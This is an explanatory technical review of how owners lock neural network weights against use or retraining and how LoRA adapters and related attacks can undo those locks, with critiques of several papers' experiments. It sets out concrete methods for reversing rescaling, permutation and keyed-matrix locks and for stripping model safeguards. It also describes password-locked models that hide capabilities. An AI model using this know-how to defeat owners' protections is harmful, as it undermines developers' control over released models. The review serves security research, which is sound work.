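# Adapter-Based Fine-Tuning as an Attack on Weight-Locked Neural Networks

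## What is a weight-locked network, and what is an adapter attack?

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the network on their own machines and train it further. Some developers deliberately publish the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), these "open-weight" models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year. Other owners never intend to release their weights. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) begins with a company that licenses a model, or installs it on a customer's hardware, and then loses track of a full working copy.

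In both cases the owner has given up most of the usual means of control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When outside evaluators found an April 2025 update of GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, the company went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, because the model's weights are public and people were downloading it more than three million times a month. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs don't help much either, because a user who runs the model can leave them out, and a licence forbids misuse but doesn't prevent it.

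A weight lock is a change the owner makes to a network's weights or architecture before release, meant to stop outsiders from using the model, easily retraining it, or reaching some of its capabilities. Researchers compare the locked model with an unlocked baseline, which is the same model without the lock, given the same further training. In an adapter attack, the attacker leaves the released weights unchanged and trains only a comparatively small set of added parameters, hoping that the combined network will behave as though it had never been locked.

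### Training, and how to tell whether it worked

Running a network on an input is called a forward pass. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple non-linear function, and the output becomes the next layer's input. These intermediate results are called activations. A language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss on the token that does come next is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token.

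Training adds a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers to compute each weight's gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. An optimiser then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats on more data. Fine-tuning applies this same process, usually with far less data, to a network that has already had its main training (pretraining). In full fine-tuning, every weight may change.

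Training a network takes more memory than running it. A forward pass on its own can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but training has to keep them for the backward pass. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) used this difference to build DLR-Lock, which replaces blocks of the network with long chains of thin layers that need much more memory to train than to run.

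Fine-tuning nearly always lowers the loss on its training examples, but this is weak evidence that the network has learned anything general, since a network with millions of adjustable numbers can simply memorise a few hundred examples. Researchers therefore measure held-out loss, the average error on examples not used in training. For language models, they often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Sakamoto and colleagues measured a perplexity of 14.9 on held-out web text for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, before they locked it. This corresponds to a loss of about 2.70, or roughly the uncertainty of picking among fifteen equally likely next tokens.

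Memorisation is a particular danger in lock experiments because the attacks often use tiny datasets. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tried to unlock models with as little as one worked example, repeated over many rounds of training. They used 40% of their problems to build the lock, 30% to try to unlock it, and a separate 20% to test the result. Without that separation, a model that had only memorised some answers could have been mistaken for an unlocked one.

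### LoRA and its relatives

The best-known adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. For a weight matrix W it computes

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{\rho}\,BA$$

W is a frozen matrix with d rows and k columns. Training changes only B, which is tall and thin (d by ρ), and A, which is short and wide (ρ by k). The adapter rank ρ caps the rank of the product BA, which is the number of independent directions in which the adapter can alter W's output. The constant α scales the change, and with the common Adam optimiser, tuning it has roughly the same effect as tuning the learning rate, which sets the size of the optimiser's steps.

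Full fine-tuning of a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix can change all 1,048,576 of its entries. At rank 16, B and A each hold 1,024 × 16 = 16,384 numbers, so the adapter trains 32,768, about 3% of the total. In general the count is ρ(d + k), so doubling the rank doubles the adapter's size. Across a whole model the proportion can be much smaller, because users often adapt only some of the matrices and choose a low rank. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of just over 16 million trainable parameters for LLaMA-2-70B, roughly one for every four thousand of the model's 70 billion original weights.

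The matrix A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and an attacker using LoRA starts with a model that behaves exactly like the locked one, however badly that performs. After training, the attacker can compute W' once and replace W with it, so the merged network takes no longer to run than the original.

Most of the saving is in memory, because the optimiser stores nothing for the frozen weights. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file saved for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes, with rank-4 adapters on two of the matrices in each attention block, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The adapters performed about as well as full fine-tuning. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, an adapter with 4.7 million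 trainable numbers scored 73.4%, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning, and scores varied by about half a point between runs.

Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends on the set-up. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tested ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each condition. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets but fell behind once a dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than adapters on the MLP blocks (the other main part of each layer), even with about the same number of parameters. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. An attack that reuses the settings from full fine-tuning is therefore weak, and its failure would be poor evidence that the lock works.

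Several other methods train few parameters. Bottleneck adapters are small extra layers that compress the activations to a narrow width and then expand them, which adds some computation every time the model runs. Prefix tuning places trainable vectors before the input, or before the activations at every layer, where they take up some of the length available for text. Bias-only tuning, or BitFit, trains only the constant offsets that layers add after multiplying, so it introduces no new parameters and is an adapter only in a loose sense.

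### What the different locks restrict

Some locks stop people from using the model at all without a key. Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, encrypt every parameter of a trained network with keys that they derive from one master key, and the network functions correctly only for someone who applies the right one. Wang and colleagues withhold much less. In their system, AdaLoc, the key is a list of positions in the weight vector together with the values that belong there,

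$$\kappa = \{(i, v_i) \mid i \in S\}$$

where S is a small set of high-impact weights. Locking sets those weights to zero and unlocking writes the values back. Without the key, accuracy on CIFAR-100, an image test with a hundred classes, fell to 1.02%, about what guessing gives. The secret can also sit in the input: Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, make a vision model unusable unless the user inserts a hidden trigger into each image.

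A lock on retraining leaves the model working for everyone and interferes only with further training. Sakamoto and colleagues trace this use of the term to *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, 2025), which proposed making training so slow and unstable that nobody could expect it to converge on any downstream task. A follow-up, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), defines the defender's aim as making retraining take as many steps as possible without spoiling the model. Sakamoto and colleagues instead count GPU-hours and call the ratio to the unlocked baseline the locking factor. Their lock doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless retraining, so users with innocent purposes also need more GPU-hours, but a malicious user can't avoid the increase by choosing a different dataset.

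The remaining group hides a particular capability. Greenblatt and colleagues made password-locked models by fine-tuning a strong language model to give a strong model's answer when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answer otherwise. In the coding experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model learned to write code like that of Pythia-1B, a far smaller model, when the password was missing. A locked model still attempts the task, but does it badly. The researchers built these models mainly to test whether evaluators could find abilities that a model does not show, rather than as products.

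"Unlearning" is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. It aims at a similar restriction, but nobody has a password. When an unlearned capability returns after fine-tuning, the score alone isn't enough to tell whether fine-tuning uncovered a hidden capability or taught it again. The password lock avoids this ambiguity because Greenblatt and colleagues put the capability there, so they know it is present.

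Researchers have used "locking" for all of these, and the same result can mean success for one lock and failure for another. Suppose an attacker gets the locked model to the baseline's held-out performance but needs ten times the baseline's compute. A lock on retraining has succeeded, because it was only meant to increase the compute required. But if the task was to recover one hidden skill and the baseline took a few minutes on a single GPU, ten times that is still trivial and the capability lock has failed. For a keyed model, the relevant measure is how useful the network becomes without the key. An attack that raises a classifier's accuracy from 1% to 60% has partly broken the lock, even if the owner's version scores 90%.

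### The attacker

Researchers mostly assume a strong attacker. Sakamoto and colleagues specify one who has all the published weights but not the owner's private information, knows exactly how the lock works, and has far less compute than it would take to pretrain an equivalent model or to distill one by training a new network to imitate the locked model's outputs. The private information is the withheld weight values for AdaLoc and a string of text for a password-locked model.

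Kerckhoffs's principle, from an 1883 treatise on military cryptography, is that a defence should hold even when the enemy knows how it works and lacks only the secret. An adaptive attacker uses this knowledge to choose the attack, and several simple locks fail immediately against such an attacker. For example, in a network whose non-linear function is ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones to zero), an owner can divide one layer's weights by a large constant and multiply the next layer's by the same constant. This makes training much harder without changing the outputs. But an attacker who knows the trick can compare the sizes of the two layers' weights and scale them back.

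The limit on the attacker's budget excludes two kinds of attacker. The first can afford to pretrain its own model, which no lock can prevent. The second distils the locked model, which costs about as much and requires only good outputs to imitate. A lock on retraining leaves those outputs available by design. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues exclude the same two kinds of attacker. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who may fine-tune, prune, distil or insert adapters, but who has little data resembling the original training set. They exclude only attacks on the secure hardware that stores the key. Distillation is less of a threat to their keyed model than to a model locked only against retraining, because a keyed model that answers at random produces little worth imitating.

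Even within these limits, complete protection is unavailable. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make removing them more laborious. Whether such a defence is worth having depends on who is fine-tuning the model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", which aims to prevent accidental misuse, from a "security regime", which involves motivated attackers of varying skill and budget. A lock that an expert can remove in an afternoon might still help prevent accidental misuse.

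### Why an attacker would try an adapter first

An attacker with little compute will naturally consider the training method that needs the least. According to Thinking Machines Lab, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as running the same model, while LoRA needs a set-up only slightly larger than the one that runs it. The software is also ready-made, and an example in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) shows that a user can turn on LoRA with two extra commands in Hugging Face's PEFT library. Adapters are correspondingly common. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts the number of LoRAs on the Hugging Face Hub, the main public site for sharing models, in the hundreds of thousands.

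Ease of sharing may matter more than any of this. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that attackers can cooperate. One of them recovers an unlocked model and passes it to the rest, so the work is done once instead of once per user. With an adapter attack, the others already have the locked weights and would need only the adapter, a file of perhaps tens of megabytes. This kind of sharing has precedent, since Casper and colleagues count thousands of shared text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Downloads also concentrate on a few popular files, so one working adapter could reach many people. In a November 2026 census of public adapters for seven widely used models, *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated* (2026) found that 1% of the adapters accounted for 30% of the month's downloads.

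An adapter attack may not work, even though it takes few resources. Hu and colleagues based LoRA on the hypothesis that adapting a pretrained model to a new task takes only a low-rank change to its weights, and they did not expect this to hold for every task. They wrote that if the new task were in a different language from the pretraining data, retraining the whole model could certainly beat a small adapter. Their evidence also comes from ordinary pretrained models, whereas the owner of a locked network chooses how the lock changes the weights and can choose a high-rank change that a low-rank adapter might not be able to undo.

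## Can a low-rank change cancel a lock in principle?

If the original weight matrix is W and the released one is W + E, then E is everything the lock changed. An attacker who trains a rank-ρ LoRA adapter on the released matrix gets W + E + BA (absorbing the constant α/ρ into B), which equals W only if BA = −E. LoRA's two factors can produce every matrix of rank at most ρ, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* points out, but none of higher rank. So some rank-ρ adapter can restore W exactly if and only if E has rank at most ρ.

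An adapter whose rank is too low can still remove part of E, and the singular values of E determine how much. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces acting in mutually perpendicular directions, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the sizes of those pieces. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best a rank-ρ adapter can do is cancel the ρ largest pieces, which leaves

$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}(BA)\le\rho}\|E+BA\|_F=\sqrt{\sigma_{\rho+1}^2+\sigma_{\rho+2}^2+\cdots}$$

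The Frobenius norm on the left is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values.

Suppose E has singular values 10, 3, 1 and 0.5, so its norm is √110.25 = 10.5. The best rank-1 adapter cancels the 10 and leaves √10.25 ≈ 3.2, about 30% of E. The best rank-2 adapter leaves √1.25 ≈ 1.1, or about 11%, and removing all of E takes rank 4. Low-rank adapters do well here because the singular values fall quickly. If all four were equal, the rank-1 adapter would leave 87% of E and the rank-2 adapter 71%. An owner worried about low-rank adapters would therefore want to spread the change evenly over many directions.

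### Low-rank and high-rank locks

*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) uses adapters to build a lock. Its system, Locket, lets a chatbot provider sell features such as mathematics or coding separately. The provider trains one adapter per feature to make the model refuse requests for that feature, then merges the adapters for any features a client hasn't paid for into the model. Adding the adapters together without scaling made the model refuse everything, so Locket scales the sum down whenever its largest singular value exceeds a threshold.

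Scaling doesn't change rank, and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. If a provider published a model with three such adapters merged into a matrix, each of rank 16, E would have rank at most 48, and a rank-48 adapter could cancel it exactly. But Locket is designed on the assumption that clients reach the model only through the provider's service, where they can't fine-tune it. The reported attack success rate of at most 5% is for adversarial prompts. The threat model excludes adapter attacks, so the experiments give no evidence about resistance to them.

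The number of weights a lock changes is a poor guide to the rank of the change. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) lists several schemes that disguise weights so that they are useful only with secrets held in secure hardware. One of them, LoRO, adds a dense mask that can alter every entry of a matrix, but it builds the mask from low-rank factors, so an adapter of the same rank could cancel it. Another, NNSplitter, alters only about 0.002% of the entries, or about 336 in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. If these were scattered at random, most would be the only altered entry in their row and column, and each of those would add one to the rank, for a total of roughly 300. If the alterations are also similar in size, the singular values are too, and the best rank-16 adapter leaves about 97% of the lock's change, E.

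The same arithmetic applies to scattered deletions, such as the zeroed weights in a withheld-weight key. Raising the adapter's rank to 300 would allow near-complete repair but require training about 2.5 million numbers to fix 336. An attacker who knew which entries the owner had altered would do better to train those entries directly.

Shuffling a layer is harder still to undo with an adapter. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes a scheme that reorders each layer's weights with secret permutations and keeps the permutations in secure hardware. If P is a permutation of the rows, then

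$$E = PW - W = (P - I)W$$

When W is invertible, the rank of E is the number of rows minus the number of cycles in the permutation. A cycle is a closed loop of rows that take one another's places, and a row that stays put counts as one cycle. Swapping two rows gives a change of rank 1. A random shuffle of 1,024 rows has seven or eight cycles on average, so E has a rank of about 1,016, close to the maximum.

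High rank makes these locks hard for an adapter to cancel, but an attacker may be able to undo them by other means. A shuffled matrix still contains all the original rows, so someone who works out their order can restore it without any training. The structure of a disguise can also help an attacker remove it. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks ArrowCloak, which adds a shared mask vector to the weights before shuffling them, by exploiting the scheme's low-rank structure.

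### Other weights may do the job

An attacker only needs the adapted network to produce the right outputs on the inputs they care about, which does not require recovering W. Many different sets of weights may produce those outputs.

*How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (Conangla Planes, 2026) analyzes how closely a rank-ρ adapter on the query matrix of a single attention head can reproduce the attention pattern of a known target. The query matrix helps determine how much each token attends to the others. The paper weights the change to this matrix by the queries and keys that occur in the task, then computes the singular values of the result. The singular values of the change alone aren't enough, because a large one has no effect if the task's inputs never use its direction, while a smaller one may matter on almost every input.

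In the example above, if the task never used the direction with singular value 10, a rank-1 adapter could cancel the direction with singular value 3 instead. But if the task relied heavily on the direction with singular value 1, the 11% of E left by the best rank-2 adapter could do a lot of damage. These bounds apply to attention patterns in one head, not to the whole model's loss, because later layers may amplify or cancel the error.

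In *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA*, Rushka and Klabjan (2026) analyse an extreme case, a loss that depends only on the trace of a matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries). They prove that LoRA reaches zero loss at any rank, as full fine-tuning does, but the two methods arrive at very different matrices. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and a rank-16 adapter, their formula puts the expected squared distance between the two solutions at about 64 times the squared norm of the full fine-tuning solution. This loss is unusually easy to satisfy because it constrains only one number. Real tasks constrain the weights much more, though usually not completely.

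*The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) gives the most general result, a rank that is enough to turn one network into another. It starts with L consecutive linear layers, each with a rank-ρ adapter. Let E now be the difference between the target matrix and the product of the frozen ones. If the relevant matrices are invertible, the smallest achievable error, measured by its largest singular value, is σ_{ρL+1}(E). The ranks therefore add across layers, so rank-1 adapters on two layers can achieve the same error as a rank-2 adapter on one.

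For networks with ReLU, suppose that every layer has width D and that the frozen network is M times as deep as the target. Zeng and Lee use M frozen layers to imitate each target layer, and prove that an exact match exists if

$$\rho \ge \max_i \frac{\operatorname{rank}\left(\overline{W}_i-\prod_{l\in P_i}W_l\right)}{M}$$

where $\overline{W}_i$ is the target's i-th weight matrix and P_i is the group of frozen layers that imitates it. The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded, that the frozen matrices and certain low-rank corrections to them are invertible, and that the attacker can retrain the biases as well. Large biases keep the ReLUs switched on in all but the last layer of each group, so those layers behave linearly and the earlier result applies. For randomly drawn weights, a rank of D/M is enough. A random 32-layer network of width 1,024 could therefore imitate a 4-layer one exactly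 with rank-128 adapters, although these would contain twice as many trainable numbers as the target's weight matrices.

This helps an attacker less than it seems to. The unlocked network usually has the same depth as the locked one, so M = 1 and the required rank is just the rank of the change in each layer, as it was for a single matrix. For transformers of equal size, Zeng and Lee prove that rank-D/2 adapters, mainly on the attention matrices, are enough. At D = 1,024, a rank-D/2 adapter has rank 512 and 1,048,576 trainable numbers, as many as the matrix it modifies. The proof also leaves out skip connections, which all modern language models use to carry each block's input around it.

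These ranks are sufficient but may not be necessary. In Zeng and Lee's tests on small ReLU networks, low-rank adapters trained by gradient descent came closer to the target than the adapters from their construction. So we can't use the theorem to show that a lock is safe from adapters below the stated rank.

### An adapter can exist and still be hard to find

Zeng and Lee explicitly set aside optimisation and generalisation, but an attacker has to deal with both because they usually don't know E and must find a good adapter by gradient descent on a limited set of examples.

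Rushka and Klabjan prove that, for the simple task of approximating a known matrix by BA, LoRA training by gradient descent converges to the best adapter, the Eckart–Young optimum, in the limit of very small steps. However, their result uses spectral initialisation, which takes the starting values from the singular vectors of that matrix. For a lock, the matrix is −E, and an attacker who knew it could subtract E directly.

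Sakamoto and colleagues give an example in which gradient descent fails for the defender. They took a two-layer ReLU network trained on handwritten digits and searched for weights that kept its outputs the same but were far from the starting point or had a much more sharply curved loss. They tried 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates, and no run found such weights, even though the rescaling of two ReLU layers mentioned earlier produces them exactly. Training can therefore fail to reach a solution that provably exists, and this applies to an attacker's adapter as much as to a defender's lock.

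### Locks built on symmetries

That rescaling is a symmetry, meaning a change to the weights that leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The rank argument has little bearing on locks of this kind. Dividing a layer by 100 gives E = −0.99W, which has full rank whenever W does, so no low-rank adapter could restore W. But the attacker doesn't need to restore W, because the released model already works as well as the original and only needs to train normally.

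How badly rescaling hampers training depends on the constant. Sakamoto and colleagues consider a product of two matrices, with one divided by a and the other multiplied by a. They prove that the condition number of the loss, which is the ratio of its steepest curvature to its shallowest, grows at least in proportion to a⁴. The loss becomes a² times more curved in the weights of the shrunken matrix and a² times less curved in those of the enlarged one, so a step size small enough for the first is far too small for the second.

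In a test of this rescaling with 64 × 64 matrices and a = 100, plain stochastic gradient descent diverged at two of three learning rates. At the third, it stalled at a loss orders of magnitude above the one it reached without the rescaling. Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, converged at all three rates, but more slowly. Since people generally fine-tune language models with Adam or a similar optimizer, the rescaling would be much less effective even against an attacker who hadn't noticed it.

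An attacker who does notice can undo the rescaling, and can put the weights back in a standard form even when the lock is more elaborate. Suppose the owner inserts an invertible matrix A between two consecutive linear maps, releasing AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ in place of W₁ and W₂. The attacker multiplies the released matrices together, which cancels A, and computes the singular value decomposition of the product, UΣVᵀ. The attacker then splits it into UΣ^{1/2} and Σ^{1/2}Vᵀ, two balanced factors that don't depend on the owner's choice of A. These may differ from the original W₂ and W₁, but that doesn't matter for fine-tuning.

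It does matter for model merging, which combines models fine-tuned from the same public model by adding up their weight changes. This works only if corresponding weights play the same role in each model. *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) exploits this with MergeLock, which inserts secret invertible matrices into the attention layers and uses them as the key. The researchers protected a vision model fine-tuned to recognise scenes and merged it with each of seven other models in turn. Average accuracy fell from 78.1% to 3.8%, and trying to realign the weights before merging raised it only to 5.4%.

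That attempt was too weak a test because it searched only for a rotation, and MergeLock also stretches and mixes directions in ways that no rotation can undo. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that can use any matrix and takes the public pretrained model as its reference. Fine-tuning had changed the weights by only a hundredth to a thousandth of their size, so the protected weights were essentially the public ones multiplied by the secret matrix, and least squares could estimate that matrix's inverse. Across eight image datasets, merged accuracy on the protected task rose from 5.10% with MergeLock to 66.39% after the attack, compared with 67.23% for models that had never been protected.

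To undo a lock that shuffles neurons, Guo and colleagues match each row of the locked weights to the most similar row of the public model. They prove that this recovers the order exactly if fine-tuning changed the weights by less than half the distance to the nearest reordering. The attacker can then reverse a change of almost full rank by reordering rows, without an adapter or training data.

Their proposed countermeasure pushes the attention weights further from the public model during fine-tuning, before applying the secret matrices. The same attack then recovered only 27.42%, and the protected models lost less than a point of accuracy on their own tasks. A hidden symmetry is evidently much harder to reverse when the attacker has no similar model to compare against.

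### Keyed symmetries and "Secret Coordinates"

*Secret Coordinates*, a 2026 MIT project by Choi, gives a fairly precise account of what protection a symmetry can offer against adapters if it leaves the model's outputs and the rank of every update unchanged. The owner picks a symmetry with a secret key and publishes the transformed weights. Authorised users reverse the transformation, edit the model and reapply the transformation, while everyone else has to edit the published weights. Choi measures protection as the minimum resources needed for a successful edit without the key divided by the minimum needed with it, for a stated family of edits and a stated budget.

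The main theorem concerns a two-layer linear model with d hidden features. The useful edit multiplies each feature by its own factor, which makes it a diagonal matrix D with d adjustable numbers. The owner hides the features with a random rotation R, and the same edit then becomes RDRᵀ, which is usually a dense matrix. An attacker who still trains one factor per visible feature can match only the diagonal of RDRᵀ. On average, this captures 2/(d + 2) of the squared size of the edit, or about 0.2% when d is 1,024. The theorem requires the entries of D to sum to zero, because rotation doesn't change an edit that scales all the features equally.

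Choi makes a similar prediction for edits confined to separate blocks of features, such as attention heads. With H equal blocks, an attacker who edits the visible blocks should capture about 1/H of the change. This estimate comes from counting dimensions, and it matched the results of simulations with random rotations.

LoRA largely escapes the restriction because multiplying an update UVᵀ by invertible matrices on either side, as the symmetry does, doesn't change its rank. In Choi's simulations, dense low-rank attacks recovered the hidden edit once their rank reached that of the edit. An edit to 8 of 1,024 features takes 8 numbers with the key and about 16,000 without it, using a rank-8 adapter, but an adapter of that size is still small and takes little compute to train.

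Another test replaced the rotation with a badly scaled invertible matrix. The edit was still possible in principle, but standard optimisers had more difficulty finding it on the same training budget. Choi lists preconditioning, more careful tuning and aligning the weights to a public reference as likely ways around this. Guo and colleagues used such alignment to reverse MergeLock. Choi leaves open which symmetries would be available in a real transformer and how well they would withstand these attacks.

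## Can adapters restore a model that is unusable without its key?

Fine-tuning a locked image classifier on labelled images will usually make it more accurate, but this doesn't show that the attacker has undone the lock, because labelled images are enough to train a classifier from scratch. Suppose a locked network scores 1% and fine-tuning on 10,000 images raises that to 60%. If fine-tuning a public network on the same images would have reached 85%, the attacker gained nothing by stealing the locked one.

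Experiments on keyed locks need a fresh-model control, which trains an unrelated network with the attacker's data and compute. The control can start from random weights or from a public pretrained model. An attack that beats training from random weights shows that the locked weights still hold usable knowledge. To show that the weights were worth stealing, the attack must also beat the same training applied to the best public model available to the attacker.

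### Withholding the largest weights

To lock a network with AdaLoc, Wang and colleagues rank the neurons in every layer (or the filters, in an image network) by the sum of the absolute values of their incoming weights. The weights of the top 5% of neurons form the key, and the released copy has zeros in their place. When the owner adapts the model to a new task, training changes only the weights in the key, so the owner can send out a new key without replacing the released network.

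Restricting updates in this way does little harm to accuracy for authorised users. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-152 image network reached 88.88% accuracy when only the key was trained, compared with 87.35% for full fine-tuning. Accuracy depends heavily on which weights are trained. It reached only 28.57% when a random 5% of neurons were trained, and 10.31% when the 5% with the smallest weights were trained.

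Removing the key brought accuracy close to chance on every model tested. A vision transformer fell from 81.4% to 1.2% on CIFAR-100, and the language model BERT fell from 87.2% to 25.3% on a news task with four categories. These measurements are better evidence that the lock works than the theoretical explanation from Wang and colleagues, which is that zeroing the largest 5% of weights in every layer shrinks a bound on the variance of the network's output exponentially with depth. Low variance doesn't make a classifier useless, because dividing all the class scores by a thousand leaves their order unchanged.

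### What AdaLoc's figures measure

Wang and colleagues locked a ResNet-152 for recognising handwritten digits, adapted it to CIFAR-100, and then measured its accuracy without the key. Accuracy was 1.02% with AdaLoc, compared with 87.01% for AdvParams, 86.20% for NNSplitter and 76.26% for CoreLocker. None of these figures comes from an attacker with limited data. With AdaLoc, everything the network learned about CIFAR-100 was in the key, so removing the key removed it. With the three earlier schemes, training could also change the released weights, which kept those changes after the key was removed.

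This is a reasonable test of whether a lock survives the owner's updates, but it is less informative about theft. Full fine-tuning of an ordinary ResNet-152, pretrained on the public ImageNet photo collection, reached 87.35% on the same task. Anyone with enough data to reach 87.01% with the locked network could have done as well by fine-tuning the ordinary one.

Wang and colleagues tested only one of the attacks their threat model allows, fine-tuning. They rely on the analysis in their earlier CoreLocker paper for distillation, pruning and inserted adapters, so the AdaLoc results include no LoRA attack. The attacker had up to 20% of the data, or about 12,000 images for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 10,000 for each CIFAR dataset.

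| Dataset | Guessing | Best accuracy after the attack | With the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 28.3% | 92.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 26.6% | 91.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 6.1% | 88.88% |

The recovered accuracies are surprisingly low. A linear classifier trained from scratch on 12,000 Fashion-MNIST images typically reaches around 80%, so the attacker would have done far better to train a new model on the same data than to adapt the stolen network. The paper doesn't include this baseline, which would have made the gap obvious.

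An AdaLoc-locked network may be an exceptionally bad starting point for training, or the attack may have been weak. The AdaLoc paper doesn't report the learning rate or number of training steps, which would help rule out a weak attack. CoreLocker also disables influential channels, yet a CoreLocker network reached 80.07% on CIFAR-10 without its key after training on that dataset. CoreLocker's attacker had more data than AdaLoc's, but the gap in results is large enough that a weak attack seems at least as likely as a bad starting point.

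An adaptive attacker could also train only the missing weights, which are visible as zeros. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that hiding their positions would add no security, and their results show that these are by far the best 5% of weights to train, at least for users who start from the original values. Starting from zero is harder because, in a plain ReLU network without biases, a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero receives no gradient, so ordinary fine-tuning can't revive it. An attacker who noticed this would start from small random values instead. Wang and colleagues don't analyze attackers who exploit the key-selection rule.

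In principle, a LoRA adapter could also replace the missing weights. Zeroing 51 of the 1,024 neurons in a layer removes 51 rows of its weight matrix, plus 51 columns if the previous layer has the same lock. The change then has rank at most 102, so an adapter of that rank could cancel it. The hard part is finding the right adapter from limited data. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that cracking a multi-layer network might take a supercomputer millions of years, but other values may serve the attacker as well as the originals.

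### A low-rank key

Wang and colleagues argue that a LoRA adapter can't serve as a key, because the model underneath still works without it. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, get around this by damaging the underlying model first. They split each weight matrix W into its few largest singular components, L, and a remainder W̃, and release only the remainder. An authorised user's adapter then has to supply L as well as its own task-specific change BA:

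$$\tilde W+\tilde B\tilde A=W+BA,\qquad \tilde B\tilde A=L+BA$$

Because this enlarged adapter contains L, Ahn and colleagues also protect it. They move its largest components into secure hardware as a restoration key and apply a random rotation to the factors of the remainder, so that the stored file looks like an ordinary adapter.

By default L has rank 4, so a rank-4 adapter could restore W exactly. For the main network of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator, an attacker would have to find values for about 1.7 million adapter parameters, compared with 873 million parameters in the network itself.

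Removing so little does a lot of damage, though how much depends on the model. Stable Diffusion's CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well an image matches its caption, fell from 0.267 to 0.118. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, rose by 120 for GPT-2 and by 8,793 for Llama 3. But Sana-0.6B, a compact image generator, still drew recognisable dogs and aeroplanes after losing four components per matrix. Ahn and colleagues had to remove 16 per matrix to destroy its pictures completely.

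They then fine-tuned locked copies of Stable Diffusion on between 100 and 100,000 examples. For comparison, they attacked a copy locked with NNSplitter, which had altered just 2,295 weights.

| CLIP score (unlocked model: 0.267) | Before attack | 100 examples | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 0.187 | 0.240 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.251 |
| LoREnc, 4 components removed | 0.118 | 0.137 | 0.159 | 0.211 | 0.231 |
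| LoREnc, 64 components removed | 0.132 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.187 |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that even with 100,000 examples, performance stays far below the original. That seems to overstate the lock's strength. With four components removed, the attack closed about three quarters of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores, and the score was still rising as the data increased. The training runs were also short. Each went through its data only once, in batches of 32, which means three or four training steps with 100 examples and about 3,100 with 100,000. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training, and a real attacker could go through a small dataset many times.

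Removing 64 components gave much better protection but slowed the part of the model timed on a smartphone by 28%, compared with 0.2% for removing four.

The paper doesn't specify whether the attack trained all the weights or an adapter, and it reports no attack with rank-4 adapters on the locked matrices, which is the most obvious attack on this design. It also lacks a fresh-model control, and whether the attack counts as a success depends on which control is used. A generator trained from random weights for 3,100 steps would draw almost nothing recognisable, so most of the recovered quality must have come from the locked weights. But an attacker who could download a public model as good as Stable Diffusion would start at about 0.267 and have no use for a repaired copy scoring 0.231. The partial recovery matters most to owners whose models are better than anything public, and they also have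 the most reason to lock them.

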